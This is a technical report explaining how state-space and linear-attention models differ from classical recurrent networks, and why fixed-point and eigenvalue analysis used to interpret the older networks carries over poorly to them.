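# State-space and linear-attention models: why fixed-point and eigenvalue analysis of recurrent networks does not carry over

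## Two places to put a nonlinearity in a sequence model

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a text or the samples of a sound recording, one element at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has processed. This summary is the *hidden state*, a vector or matrix passed from one time step to the next. The *recurrence* is the rule that computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current input. Recurrent networks were the usual choice for modelling language for many years, until transformers replaced them. A transformer's attention layers compare each element directly with every earlier one instead of using a fixed-size summary.

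Recurrence has since returned in two closely related families, state-space models (SSMs) and linear-attention models. Both update the hidden state with a linear rule and put most of their nonlinear functions between layers. This makes them fast to train, but it also removes the nonlinear recurrence whose fixed points (hidden states that the recurrence maps to themselves) researchers had studied to explain older recurrent networks.

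### The recurrences side by side

The classical network computes

$$h_t = \varphi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input vector at step $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state. For text, $x_t$ represents the current token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$, which are the same at every step. The function $\varphi$ is nonlinear, typically the hyperbolic tangent, which maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. Each step applies $\varphi$ to an expression that includes the previous state, so whatever remains of an input from a hundred steps ago has been through $\varphi$ about a hundred times.

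The Structured State Space sequence model, or S4, which Gu, Goel and Ré introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), starts from a linear differential equation familiar in control theory, $h'(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)$. Choosing a step size $\Delta$ turns the equation into a step-by-step rule:

$$h_t = \bar A h_{t-1} + \bar B x_t, \qquad y_t = \sigma(C h_t + D x_t).$$

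In S4, the input $x_t$ is a single number, one channel of the full input vector, and the state $h_t$ holds $N$ numbers. The transition matrix $\bar A$ carries the old state forward, $\bar B$ writes the input into the state, $C$ reads the state out, and $D$ passes the current input straight to the output. The bars mark the versions of $A$ and $B$ discretized with step size $\Delta$. A layer runs an independent copy of this system for each channel and mixes the results with a linear map at each time step. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts only on the output $y_t$, so $h_t$ passes to step $t+1$ without going through $\sigma$. This layer-wise nonlinearity is the second of the two places to put a nonlinearity in a sequence model.

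A simpler variant, S4D, came from *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (2022). It makes $A$ diagonal, with entries $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$, so that each coordinate of the state follows its own one-number recurrence and ignores the others. The control-theoretic survey *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (2024) gives the conversion to discrete steps in matrix form. For a single coordinate $h$ of the state, with its own $\lambda$ and its own entry $\beta$ of $B$, the conversion comes to

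$$h_t = e^{\lambda\Delta}\,h_{t-1} + \frac{e^{\lambda\Delta} - 1}{\lambda}\,\beta\,x_t.$$

For example, with $\lambda = -1$, $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, a coordinate keeps 90.5% of its old value at each step and adds 9.5% of the input. A complex $\lambda$ with a negative real part makes the coordinate oscillate as it decays.

S4 and S4D are *time-invariant*: they use the same $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ at every step, whatever the input happens to be. A *selective* layer computes them from the current input. The best-known selective model is the one that Gu and Dao (2023) presented in *Mamba*. For each channel it computes

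$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t, \qquad \bar A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}.$$

The step size $\Delta_t$, the input matrix $B_t$ and the readout $C_t$ all depend on the full input vector at step $t$. The matrix $A$ itself stays fixed, because varying $\Delta_t$ is enough to vary the transition. The effect is easiest to see with a one-number state, $A = -1$ and $B_t = 1$. Mamba sets $\Delta_t = \log(1 + e^{z_t})$, where $z_t$ is a linear function of the input, so $e^{-\Delta_t} = 1/(1+e^{z_t})$. Writing $g_t$ for $1 - e^{-\Delta_t}$, which is the familiar sigmoid function of $z_t$, gives

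$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t.$$

The gate $g_t$ controls how much of the state the input replaces, from almost none when $g_t$ is near 0 to almost all when it is near 1.

That update contains a nonlinear gate but still counts as linear, because the gate depends on $x_t$ and never on $h_{t-1}$. For a given input, the new state is a matrix times the old state plus a term that depends only on the input. From here on, *linear recurrence* means an update of this kind. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, define an SSM layer in this general form, $h_t = A(x_t)h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$, and fit S4, S4D and Mamba into it with different choices of $A$ and $b$.

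Linear attention reaches the same kind of recurrence from the transformer's side. An attention layer multiplies each input by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. Its output at step $t$ is an average of the values so far, in which $v_i$ has a weight proportional to $\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)$; this weighting is the softmax. The exponential binds every query to every key, so the layer has to store all past keys and values. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a product $\psi(q_t)\cdot\psi(k_i)$, where $\psi$ is a simple fixed function of a single vector. The query then factors out of the sum, and a running total can stand in for the whole past. Later versions often drop $\psi$ and the normalising denominator, which works well in practice according to Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated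 Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*. What is left is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t.$$

The term $v_t k_t^{\top}$ is a matrix of the products of each entry of $v_t$ with each entry of $k_t$, so the hidden state $S_t$ is also a matrix. Multiplying out gives $o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_t)$, which is a sum of the values so far, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the current query.

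The terms in this sum never decay, and Yang and colleagues point out that a model without decay has trouble forgetting. A fixed decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, as in $S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$, gives an input from $n$ steps back the weight $\gamma^n$; with $\gamma = 0.9$, about 12% is left after twenty steps. A gate replaces $\gamma$ with a matrix $G_t$ that the layer computes from the input and multiplies into $S_{t-1}$ entry by entry. Mamba also fits this form. Its successor, Mamba-2, scales the old state by a single input-dependent number $a_t$ between 0 and 1, as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes. The two families have more or less merged, and much of the difference between their members is in how they compute the decay.

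### Why training favours a linear recurrence

Training data supply the whole sequence in advance. A graphics processor could work on all its time steps at once, except that a recurrence seems to force it to finish step 1 before starting step 2. A linear recurrence escapes this. Take a one-number state and write each step as $h \mapsto ah + b$. Applying the step $(a_1, b_1)$ and then the step $(a_2, b_2)$ gives

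$$a_2(a_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2),$$

which is another update of the same form, and two numbers again describe it completely. The processor can therefore merge neighbouring steps before it knows the state that goes into them. A *parallel scan* does this in rounds. In the four-step example below, the initial state is $h_0 = 2$.

| Step | Update $(a, b)$ | After round 1 | After round 2 | $h_t$ |
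|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 4) | 5 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | (0.25, 3) | (0.25, 3) | 3.5 |
| 3 | (0.2, 3) | (0.2, 3) | (0.05, 3.6) | 3.7 |
| 4 | (0.5, 2) | (0.1, 3.5) | (0.025, 3.8) | 3.85 |

Round 1 merges step 1 with step 2 and, in parallel, step 3 with step 4. Round 2 merges the result for steps 1 and 2 into the two rows below it. Each row now holds the update that leads directly from $h_0$ to $h_t$, so all four states can be computed at once. The last is $0.025 \times 2 + 3.8 = 3.85$. Going one step at a time gives the same numbers (5, then $0.5 \times 5 + 1 = 3.5$, and so on) but takes four rounds instead of two. For a sequence of a million steps, merging reduces the number of rounds from a million to about twenty, given enough processors.

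When the state is a vector instead of a single number, $a$ becomes a matrix and each merge multiplies two matrices. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, report that a merge takes on the order of $P^3$ operations for a general matrix and a state of size $P$, but only on the order of $P$ when the matrix is diagonal. This is a large part of why diagonal transitions are so common. The speedup from a parallel scan also depends on sequence length. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, timed a parallel scan against a serial loop on the same recurrence. The scan was around 40 times faster at 65,536 steps with a small state, and more than ten times slower at 16 steps, where overhead dominated the running time.

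With matrix-valued states, a plain scan creates a lot of memory traffic because it writes out a full matrix for every time step. Yang and colleagues avoid this by cutting the sequence into chunks. Their algorithm processes the steps within each chunk in parallel, as attention does, and passes only the final state to the next chunk. Gu and Dao keep the scan but hold the states in the processor's small, fast memory and recompute them when training needs them again. Both methods rely on the same algebra as the plain scan.

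A time-invariant layer has a second route. Unrolling the S4 recurrence from a zero state, and leaving out $D$ and $\sigma$, gives

$$y_t = C\bar B x_t + C\bar A\bar B x_{t-1} + C\bar A^2\bar B x_{t-2} + \cdots$$

The weight on an input depends only on how long ago it arrived. With $\bar A = 0.5$ and $B$ and $C$ both acting as 1, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Applying the same weights at every position is a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform computes efficiently for all positions at once. Gu and colleagues trained S4 this way and switched back to the recurrence to generate text. With the recurrence, each new token takes the same amount of computation regardless of the text's length. They measured generation about 60 times faster than a comparable transformer's.

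Selective layers cannot be computed as a convolution. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) unroll a simplified Mamba layer and find that the weight on the input from step $s$ contains the product $(1-g_{s+1})(1-g_{s+2})\cdots(1-g_t)$. Every input after step $s$, up to step $t$, changes this weight, so there is no fixed list of weights to convolve with the inputs. The scan still works because it does not require the $a$'s to be equal.

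The classical network applies $\varphi$ inside the recurrence. With $\varphi = \tanh$, a one-number state, $W = 1$, and no input or bias, two steps compute $\tanh(\tanh(h))$. These two steps can't be merged into one of the same kind, because no $a$ and $b$ make $\tanh(ah + b)$ equal to $\tanh(\tanh(h))$ for every $h$. If $a$ is not zero, $\tanh(ah + b)$ gets arbitrarily close to 1 for suitable $h$, but $\tanh(\tanh(h))$ never exceeds $\tanh(1)$, about 0.76. If $a$ is zero, $\tanh(ah + b)$ is constant, but $\tanh(\tanh(h))$ is not. In general, a thousand steps can only be described as a thousand nested functions, which the processor has to evaluate from the inside out.

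A recurrence can look linear in its state without being linear. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the most popular of the classical designs, has a memory cell $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$, where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A scan could compute this update if $f_t$, $i_t$ and $z_t$ depended only on the input, but they are also nonlinear functions of the previous hidden state, which depends on $c_{t-1}$. Martin and Cundy replaced the previous hidden state in these functions with the output of a separate linear recurrence, which allowed the whole network to train in parallel. They trained it on a task that required remembering the first of about a million inputs. Linearity limits what a layer can compute, and some researchers have tried to run nonlinear recurrences in parallel instead; this report discusses both later.

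### What a full stack looks like

A single linear recurrence would make a poor language model, so designers stack many layers and put nonlinear parts between the recurrences. An embedding table turns each token into a vector. A typical layer normalises the vector, runs the recurrence, multiplies the result by a gate or applies an activation function, and adds the layer's input back (the residual connection). A feed-forward network often follows, with its own normalisation and residual connection. After the last layer, a linear map converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

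| Part | What it computes | Acts across time? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | a vector for each token | no |
| Normalisation | the same vector, rescaled to a standard size | no |
| Short convolution (in Mamba) | a weighted sum of the last few inputs | yes, over a few steps |
| Recurrence | new hidden state from old state and input | yes, over the whole past |
| Gate or activation | a nonlinear change to the layer's output | no |
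| Feed-forward network | two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them | no |
| Residual connection | the layer's input plus its output | no |

Gu and Dao combine the feed-forward network and the recurrence in one block and stack copies of it, while the small Mamba language model in *From Markov to Laplace* keeps a separate feed-forward network after the Mamba layer. In the linear transformer of Katharopoulos and colleagues, attention is the only part that acts across positions. All of these designs keep the division in the table's last column. The parts that move information through time are linear in what they carry forward, and the nonlinear functions outside them act on one time step at a time.

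The number of nonlinear functions between an early input and a late output therefore no longer grows with the distance between them. Martin and Cundy note that the nonlinear depth of such a network is its number of layers, whereas for a classical recurrent network it is the length of the sequence. Gu and colleagues compare S4 to an image-recognition network, in which each convolution is also linear and only stacking the layers makes the network nonlinear. The whole model is strongly nonlinear, even in its dependence on the distant past, because the second layer receives a nonlinear function of the first layer's hidden state.

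The two mechanisms discussed so far are both called gates, but one sits inside the recurrence and sets how much of the old state is kept, while the other multiplies the layer's output afterwards. Gu and Dao tested them separately on Selective Copying, a task that requires a model to reproduce certain tokens in order while ignoring filler that appears between them at random intervals. A plain S4 layer scored 18.3%, and wrapping it in Mamba's block, which includes an output gate, raised that to 56.4%. Making the recurrence selective without an output gate gave 97.0%, and combining the two gave 99.8%. The task is artificial and favors selection by design, but the comparison separates the effects of the two changes. An output gate can hide what the state contains at a given step but cannot keep filler from entering the state.

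Released language models use these layers both alone and combined with attention. Gu and Dao published pure Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which matched transformers about twice their size on standard tests. Larger systems have tended to keep some softmax attention. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes Jamba, a model family from AI21 Labs with seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. According to the developers' figures cited there, Jamba-1.5 stores 9 gigabytes of keys and values for a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 80 gigabytes for a transformer of comparable class. The remaining attention layers help with tasks that depend on exact retrieval from earlier text, where the review finds that attention still has the advantage. This mixture complicates explaining the model, because its memory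 of the text is split between a fixed-size hidden state and a store that grows with every token.

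## How fixed points explained nonlinear recurrent networks

We can compute a trained recurrent network's hidden state at every step from its weights, but those values alone do not explain how the network solves its task. For classical networks, which have a nonlinear function inside the recurrence, the most productive explanations came from dynamical systems theory. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed finding a network's fixed points, the hidden states that its update leaves unchanged, and studying how the state moves near them. A nonlinear network's motion can be complicated, but near a fixed point it is approximately linear and therefore easy to analyse.

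### The method step by step

A recurrent network updates its hidden state by $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. A changing input would keep changing the state, so the analysis holds the input at a constant value $x$. A fixed point is then a hidden state $h^*$ with $F(h^*, x) = h^*$. Setting $x = 0$ suits a network that has to store something between brief inputs. If a network receives a constant instruction throughout a trial, $x$ has to include that instruction.

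Running the network until it stops finds only stable fixed points, which attract nearby states. Unstable ones matter too, because they often sit on the border between regions that lead to different outcomes. Sussillo and Barak therefore turned the search into a minimisation. They worked in continuous time and remarked that discrete steps pose no difficulty. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the discrete form:

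$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h, x) - h\rVert^2.$$

This is half the squared distance that the state would move in the next step, so it is zero at every fixed point, stable or not. The procedure is:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the hidden states it visits.
2. Pick several hundred of these states and minimise $q$ from each one, changing $h$ and leaving the weights alone.
3. Keep the end points. If $q$ is zero to within numerical precision, the point is a fixed point. If $q$ is small but not zero, it is a *slow point*.
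4. At each point, compute the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one.
5. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $J$.

Starting the search from states the network has visited keeps it close to the network's normal operation. A space of hundreds of dimensions may contain fixed points that the network never comes near.

Close to a fixed point, $h_t - h^* \approx J(h_{t-1} - h^*)$. A displacement along an eigenvector is therefore multiplied by the eigenvalue $\lambda$ at each step. An eigenvector direction together with its eigenvalue makes up a *mode*. Setting $|\lambda|^t = e^{-t/\tau}$ gives the mode's time constant,

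$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|},$$

which is the number of steps the displacement takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, 0.99 gives about 100, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. If $|\lambda|$ is above 1, the displacement grows. A complex eigenvalue makes it rotate as well.

### A network with one unit

The smallest useful example is a single unit that computes $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$. With the input held at zero, it has three fixed points, at 0 and about ±0.96. The Jacobian is the slope of the function, which at a fixed point equals $2(1 - h^2)$. This is 2 at 0 and about 0.17 at the outer two points.

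A state near 0 therefore moves away. Starting from 0.01, the unit goes to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, nearly doubling each time, and passes 0.95 on the ninth step. Near 0.96, its distance from that value shrinks about sixfold per step. Having two stable fixed points under the same input is a case of multistability, and it lets this unit store one bit.

The unstable point at 0 is the threshold for changing the bit. If the state is at −0.96 and an input of +1 arrives for one step, the state rises to −0.72, still below 0, and falls back. An input of +3 takes it to about 0.80, and it then settles at +0.96. The example also shows why the search minimises $q$ rather than just running the network. From 0.3, running the network leads to 0.96, while going downhill on $q$ leads to 0, which the network would never settle on.

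The lower two fixed points merge and vanish when the constant input reaches about 0.53, so at an input of 0.54 only one remains, near 0.99. Around −0.71, however, each step moves the state by less than 0.004, so a state that starts at −0.96 takes dozens of steps to get past. In a task that lasts ten steps, this slow point works as a memory, but a search for exact fixed points would miss it.

### What the linear approximation can be trusted for

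The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies using $J$ near a fixed point if the point is *hyperbolic*, which for a step-by-step rule means that no eigenvalue of $J$ has magnitude exactly 1. Close enough to such a point, the nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation, so states that approach the point in one also approach it in the other.

The condition on the eigenvalues matters because the linear approximation can be misleading without it. The rules $h \mapsto h - h^3$ and $h \mapsto h + h^3$ both have slope 1 at zero, so the linear approximation predicts no motion in either case. But small nonzero values move slowly towards zero under the first rule and slowly away from it under the second. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) acknowledge this gap and report that it has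 not caused major trouble in practice. It is still a concern because a network needs eigenvalues close to 1 to retain information for a long time.

The theorem also does not give the size of the neighbourhood, and it does not apply at slow points, for which Sussillo and Barak offered a separate argument. Near any point, the motion is the sum of a constant drift, a term linear in the displacement, and higher-order terms. At a slow point the drift is small, so there can be a ring of displacements large enough for the linear term to outweigh the drift and small enough for it to outweigh the quadratic term. Whether such a ring exists depends on the network, so one has to check.

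### Memories, oscillations and averages

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on three trained networks. One had 1,000 units and stored three independent bits, each of which a brief pulse could set to +1 or −1. Starting from 600 visited states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the bits. Sixteen had a single unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. They then increased the size of a pulse gradually from zero to test whether the points with one unstable direction had a role in switching. The state came closer to such a point and then crossed to the other memory, much as the one-unit network does at its threshold.

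Another network, with 200 units, produced a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies a constant input specified. For each input, the network had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, and the linearized dynamics around it rotated in the plane of its two unstable directions. The oscillation ran far from this point, but the rotation speed given by the eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency. The linear approximation worked at such a distance because the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic term along all 51 trajectories.

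The last network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to store two continuous values. Sussillo and Barak found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where two modes barely decayed and the other 98 decayed fast. The sheet contained only two true fixed points, so the state drifted slowly along it. The drift was visible over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, but a trial took only about 30 seconds. A sequence of linear approximations, each taken at the slow point nearest the network's current state, reproduced its response to a pulse reasonably well.

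Networks trained on the same task tend to end up with the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights differ widely, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*. This makes the arrangement a better candidate for an explanation than any particular set of weights.

### A line attractor for sentiment

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to language. They trained the classical network and three gated architectures (the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN, or UGRNN) to label a text positive or negative. The data were 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They analysed the best network for each of the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset.

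The activity of individual units looked impossible to interpret, but after training, two or three dimensions captured about 90% of the variation in the LSTM's hidden state on Yelp reviews. Before training, the states were spread over many more dimensions. In the trained network, the state started near the middle of this low-dimensional space and drifted towards one end as the network processed a positive review, or towards the other end for a negative one.

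With the input set to zero, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. They lay along a curve whose main direction matched the weights of the final classifier. This is an approximate *line attractor*, a line of fixed or nearly fixed points that a network can use to store an accumulated quantity. States off the line quickly return to it and then stay almost still. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network from randomly chosen states it had visited before and gave it no input, it came nearly to rest within a few steps.

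To work out what a single word does, they linearised around the fixed points. Let $J^{\text{inp}}$ be the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the input. A word $x$ that comes $k$ steps before the end changes the final state by

$$J^k J^{\text{inp}} x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,\bigl(\ell_a^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x\bigr).$$

Each mode $a$ has a left eigenvector $\ell_a$, which determines how much of the word's push enters the mode, and a right eigenvector $r_a$, which gives the direction in which that push moves the state. By the end, the push has been multiplied by $\lambda_a^k$.

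Nearly all the modes decayed within a few words. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two of around 100, which correspond to eigenvalues of about 0.999 and 0.99. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the first word keeps about 84% of its effect in the slowest mode and 17% in the next two. In a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9, it would keep almost none.

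The slowest mode also responded to words as the line-attractor hypothesis predicts. Positive and negative words pushed the state along this mode in opposite directions, and neutral words had little effect. The mode's right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points. So "delicious" moves the state slightly along the line, the recurrence holds it there, and later words move it further or back. The classifier reads off the final position. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same arrangement in nearly all their networks, although the classical network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

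A running total of this kind ignores word order, so it cannot interpret "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that some further mechanism handled such phrases, because the gated networks did a few percentage points better than a model that only counts words. Their accuracy figures show a clear advantage only on Yelp. The table gives each network's lead or deficit against the word-counting model, in percentage points:

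| Network | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | −0.41 | −1.45 | −1.65 |
| UGRNN | +2.30 | −0.57 | −2.00 |
| GRU | +2.47 | −1.67 | +0.51 |
| LSTM | +1.68 | −1.60 | +0.35 |

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied what the word-counting model leaves out. They identified inputs that change how a network processes the words around them, and measured how strong these effects are and how long they last. Adding simple versions of these effects to the word-counting model recovered more than 90% of the network's advantage over it.

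### Why this counts as a mechanism

The line attractor account explains how positive and negative reviews end up in different regions of the state space, rather than just reporting that they do. Each word excites the slow mode, which moves the state along the line, and the classifier reads out the state's position. Each of these steps can be checked by computing it from the weights, and any of the checks could have failed. The slow mode might have pointed across the line, for example, or responded to neutral words as strongly as to "horrible". The account also has consequences for texts nobody has tried. Inserting a string of neutral words, or moving a positive word from the start to the end, should change the result only slightly.

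Most of the evidence consists of measured alignments, which is a weakness. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not delete the slow mode and check that accuracy fell. Their most direct test replaced the network's update with its linear approximation at the nearest fixed point, which gave an error of around 10% after one step. Over many steps the errors accumulated until the linearised and original trajectories diverged, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original.

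A linear model trained from scratch, however, came within about 3% of the LSTM. This suggests that the task needs little nonlinearity and that the linearised network performed poorly because its approximation errors accumulated. The best-known success of fixed-point analysis on language therefore concerns a computation that a linear recurrence can nearly do.

### Where the method struggles on nonlinear networks

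Holding the input constant is only a first step. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), which analyses networks that sort user requests into seven types, divides the work into finding fixed points under constant input, linearising around them, and examining how a changing input affects the dynamics. It locates stable points and saddles (points with both stable and unstable directions) in the trained networks, but leaves the other two steps for later. The last step is the hardest, and for some networks it provides most of the explanation.

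A hidden Markov model jumps at random between a few discrete states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) fed random noise to classical networks and trained them to produce output with the same statistics. Without input, each trained network settled to a single fixed point, rather than having a stable fixed point for each discrete state as in the three-bit memory.

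With noise, the hidden state circulated along closed orbits, moving slowly through regions that each favoured a different output and quickly between them. The single fixed point did not explain this, and Torre and colleagues write that standard linearisation gave them "limited insight". They instead measured how long a state starting at each location takes to change output, and how many unstable directions the Jacobian has there, whether or not the location is a fixed point.

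In the network that imitated a two-state model, this led them to two groups of three units, which they call kick neurons. Larger populations of units accumulate noise until it activates one of the groups, which starts a crossing. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the state in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Interfering with unrelated units did not disrupt the switching. This is stronger causal evidence than the sentiment study had, though the fixed point played little part in obtaining it.

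Eigenvalues can also mislead at a perfectly good fixed point. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, which suggests rapid decay, but a displacement of (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.5) after one step, about five times as long, and shrinks only later. A matrix is called *non-normal* if it lacks a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and such matrices can amplify a displacement in this way before it decays. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) reports non-normal Jacobians in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent model that processes an image over a series of internal steps. The model's fixed point is stable but moves at every step, and the hidden state trails about one step behind. An untrained model, used as a control, also had a stable fixed point at every step, so stability alone is not evidence that a network has learned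 anything.

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) object to slow-point linearisation more generally. They argue that the cutoff for calling a point slow is subjective and that a linear approximation is valid only around true fixed points. Even there, it cannot cover a region that contains several separate fixed points or the transitions between them. They instead start at a fixed point, follow the curved surface along which the slowest motion occurs, and fit a low-dimensional polynomial model to that motion.

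Marraffa and colleagues analysed a 100-unit network that receives two signals and has to report the sign of the one that a context cue selects. Earlier work had attributed the network's behaviour to a line attractor. They found that, with the signals off, the supposed line was a slow path towards one stable fixed point. With a signal on, there were two stable points, one for each answer, with an unstable point between them. The signal shifted the unstable point and so determined which answer the state would reach. A polynomial in a single variable reproduced the network's decisions.

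They also point out that a continuous line of exact fixed points is fragile. Under the rule $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1}$, for example, every state is a fixed point if $\lambda$ is exactly 1, but only zero is a fixed point if $\lambda$ is 0.999. Training is unlikely to reach such a value exactly, and even the slightest change to the weights would destroy the line.

How much this matters depends on the time scale. With $\lambda = 0.999$, a value fades by only 16% over a 175-word review, so treating the states as fixed is a harmless approximation. Over 10,000 words it would be badly wrong. Sussillo and Barak had already seen that their sheet of slow points drifts over long periods. Maheswaranathan and colleagues called their line attractor approximate and got similar results with other cutoffs. The criticism is more serious for the decision network, because its arrangement of fixed points changes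 once the signal arrives, and an analysis with the signal off misses that change.

Smith and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, addressed two practical problems: an analyst has to guess which fixed point to linearise around, and the errors pile up. They trained a second system alongside the network. At each step, a small auxiliary network $E$ takes the second system's state $a_{t-1}$ and proposes an expansion point $e_t = E(a_{t-1})$. The second system then updates with the main network's own Jacobians at that point:

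$$a_t = e_t + J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J^{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,(x_t - x).$$

Training rewards both systems for solving the task and penalises any difference between their states. It also penalises expansion points that are not close to fixed points of the main network. The result is a *switching linear system*, which is linear at each step but can change its matrices as the state moves.

On a three-bit memory task, this system simulated whole trials with much less error than the usual linearisation, even though the usual method was reset to the network's true state at every step. However, training the system and the network together can change the network being studied. On the memory task, the fixed points were arranged differently from those of an ordinary network, even when training started from the ordinary network's weights. The technique is therefore better suited to building a network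 that fixed points can explain than to explaining an existing one.

Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, avoid the ambiguity by using almost-linear networks. The state space of these networks divides into regions, and within each region the update is exactly linear apart from a constant. Solving a linear equation therefore gives any fixed point directly.

### When fixed points are informative

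Three conditions separate the cases where fixed-point analysis succeeds from those where it fails. One is that the computation takes place in a single recurrence. In the memory and sentiment networks, one hidden state carries everything the network retains from the past, and the output is a simple function of that state, so explaining how the state changes explains most of the computation.

Fixed-point analysis is also useful because the local linear approximation differs from place to place. The one-unit network can store a bit because its slope is 2 at the middle fixed point and 0.17 at the outer ones. If the Jacobian were the same everywhere, one set of eigenvalues would describe the motion completely, and mapping fixed points would add little. Smith and colleagues found such a case when they modelled recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements. Their switching system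 used the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial, so it was one linear system. Its eigenvalues still gave the frequencies of the rotations in the data, but it had no regions with different dynamics to map.

Finally, the network's states during operation must lie near fixed or slow points, or at least within the range where the linear approximation holds. The sine generator met this condition despite its wide orbits, but the noise-driven networks of Torre and colleagues did not. In a layer with a linear recurrence, the condition on the local picture is the first to fail, because the Jacobian does not depend on the hidden state.

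## What the mathematics of a layer stack leaves for fixed points to show

Fixed-point analysis adds little for a single linear layer, because the layer's Jacobian is simply its transition matrix. A model stacks dozens of layers with nonlinear functions between them, so the stack as a whole is a nonlinear system. Even so, multistability, thresholds and state-dependent eigenvalues are mostly absent while the model reads a given input, and a little linear algebra is enough to show why.

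Control theorists have published proofs of the stability part of this argument. The rest (the form of the stack's Jacobian, the numerical examples and the fixed points of text generation) comes from working through the layer equations, so readers can check it by hand.

### One fixed point for each constant input

Take a time-invariant layer with transition matrix $A$ and input matrix $B$, and hold its input at a constant $c$. A fixed point has to satisfy $h^* = Ah^* + Bc$. If every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude below 1, then 1 is not an eigenvalue, $I - A$ has an inverse, and the only solution is

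$$h^* = (I - A)^{-1}Bc.$$

Subtracting the fixed-point equation from the recurrence gives $h_t - h^* = A(h_{t-1} - h^*)$, so after $t$ steps the difference from the fixed point is $A^t(h_0 - h^*)$. The powers of such a matrix shrink to zero, so every starting state converges to $h^*$ and the layer's output settles as well.

The second layer receives an input $c_t$ that is not constant but approaches some limit $c'$. Let $h'$ be the second layer's fixed point for the constant input $c'$, and let $e_t$ be its distance from $h'$. With $A$ and $B$ now standing for the second layer's matrices,

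$$e_t = A^t e_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} A^{t-s}B\,(c_s - c').$$

High powers of $A$ suppress the early terms in the sum, and the late terms are small because $c_s$ is by then close to $c'$. So $e_t$ goes to zero, the second layer's state converges to $h'$, and its output converges too. The same argument applies to each layer above. Gates, normalisation, feed-forward networks and residual connections do not prevent this, because each is a continuous function of converging quantities. The whole stack therefore has exactly one fixed point for each constant input, and every state converges to it.

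The three-bit memory that Sussillo and Barak analysed had eight stable states with its input at zero. A stack of stable time-invariant layers can have at most one, however many layers it has.

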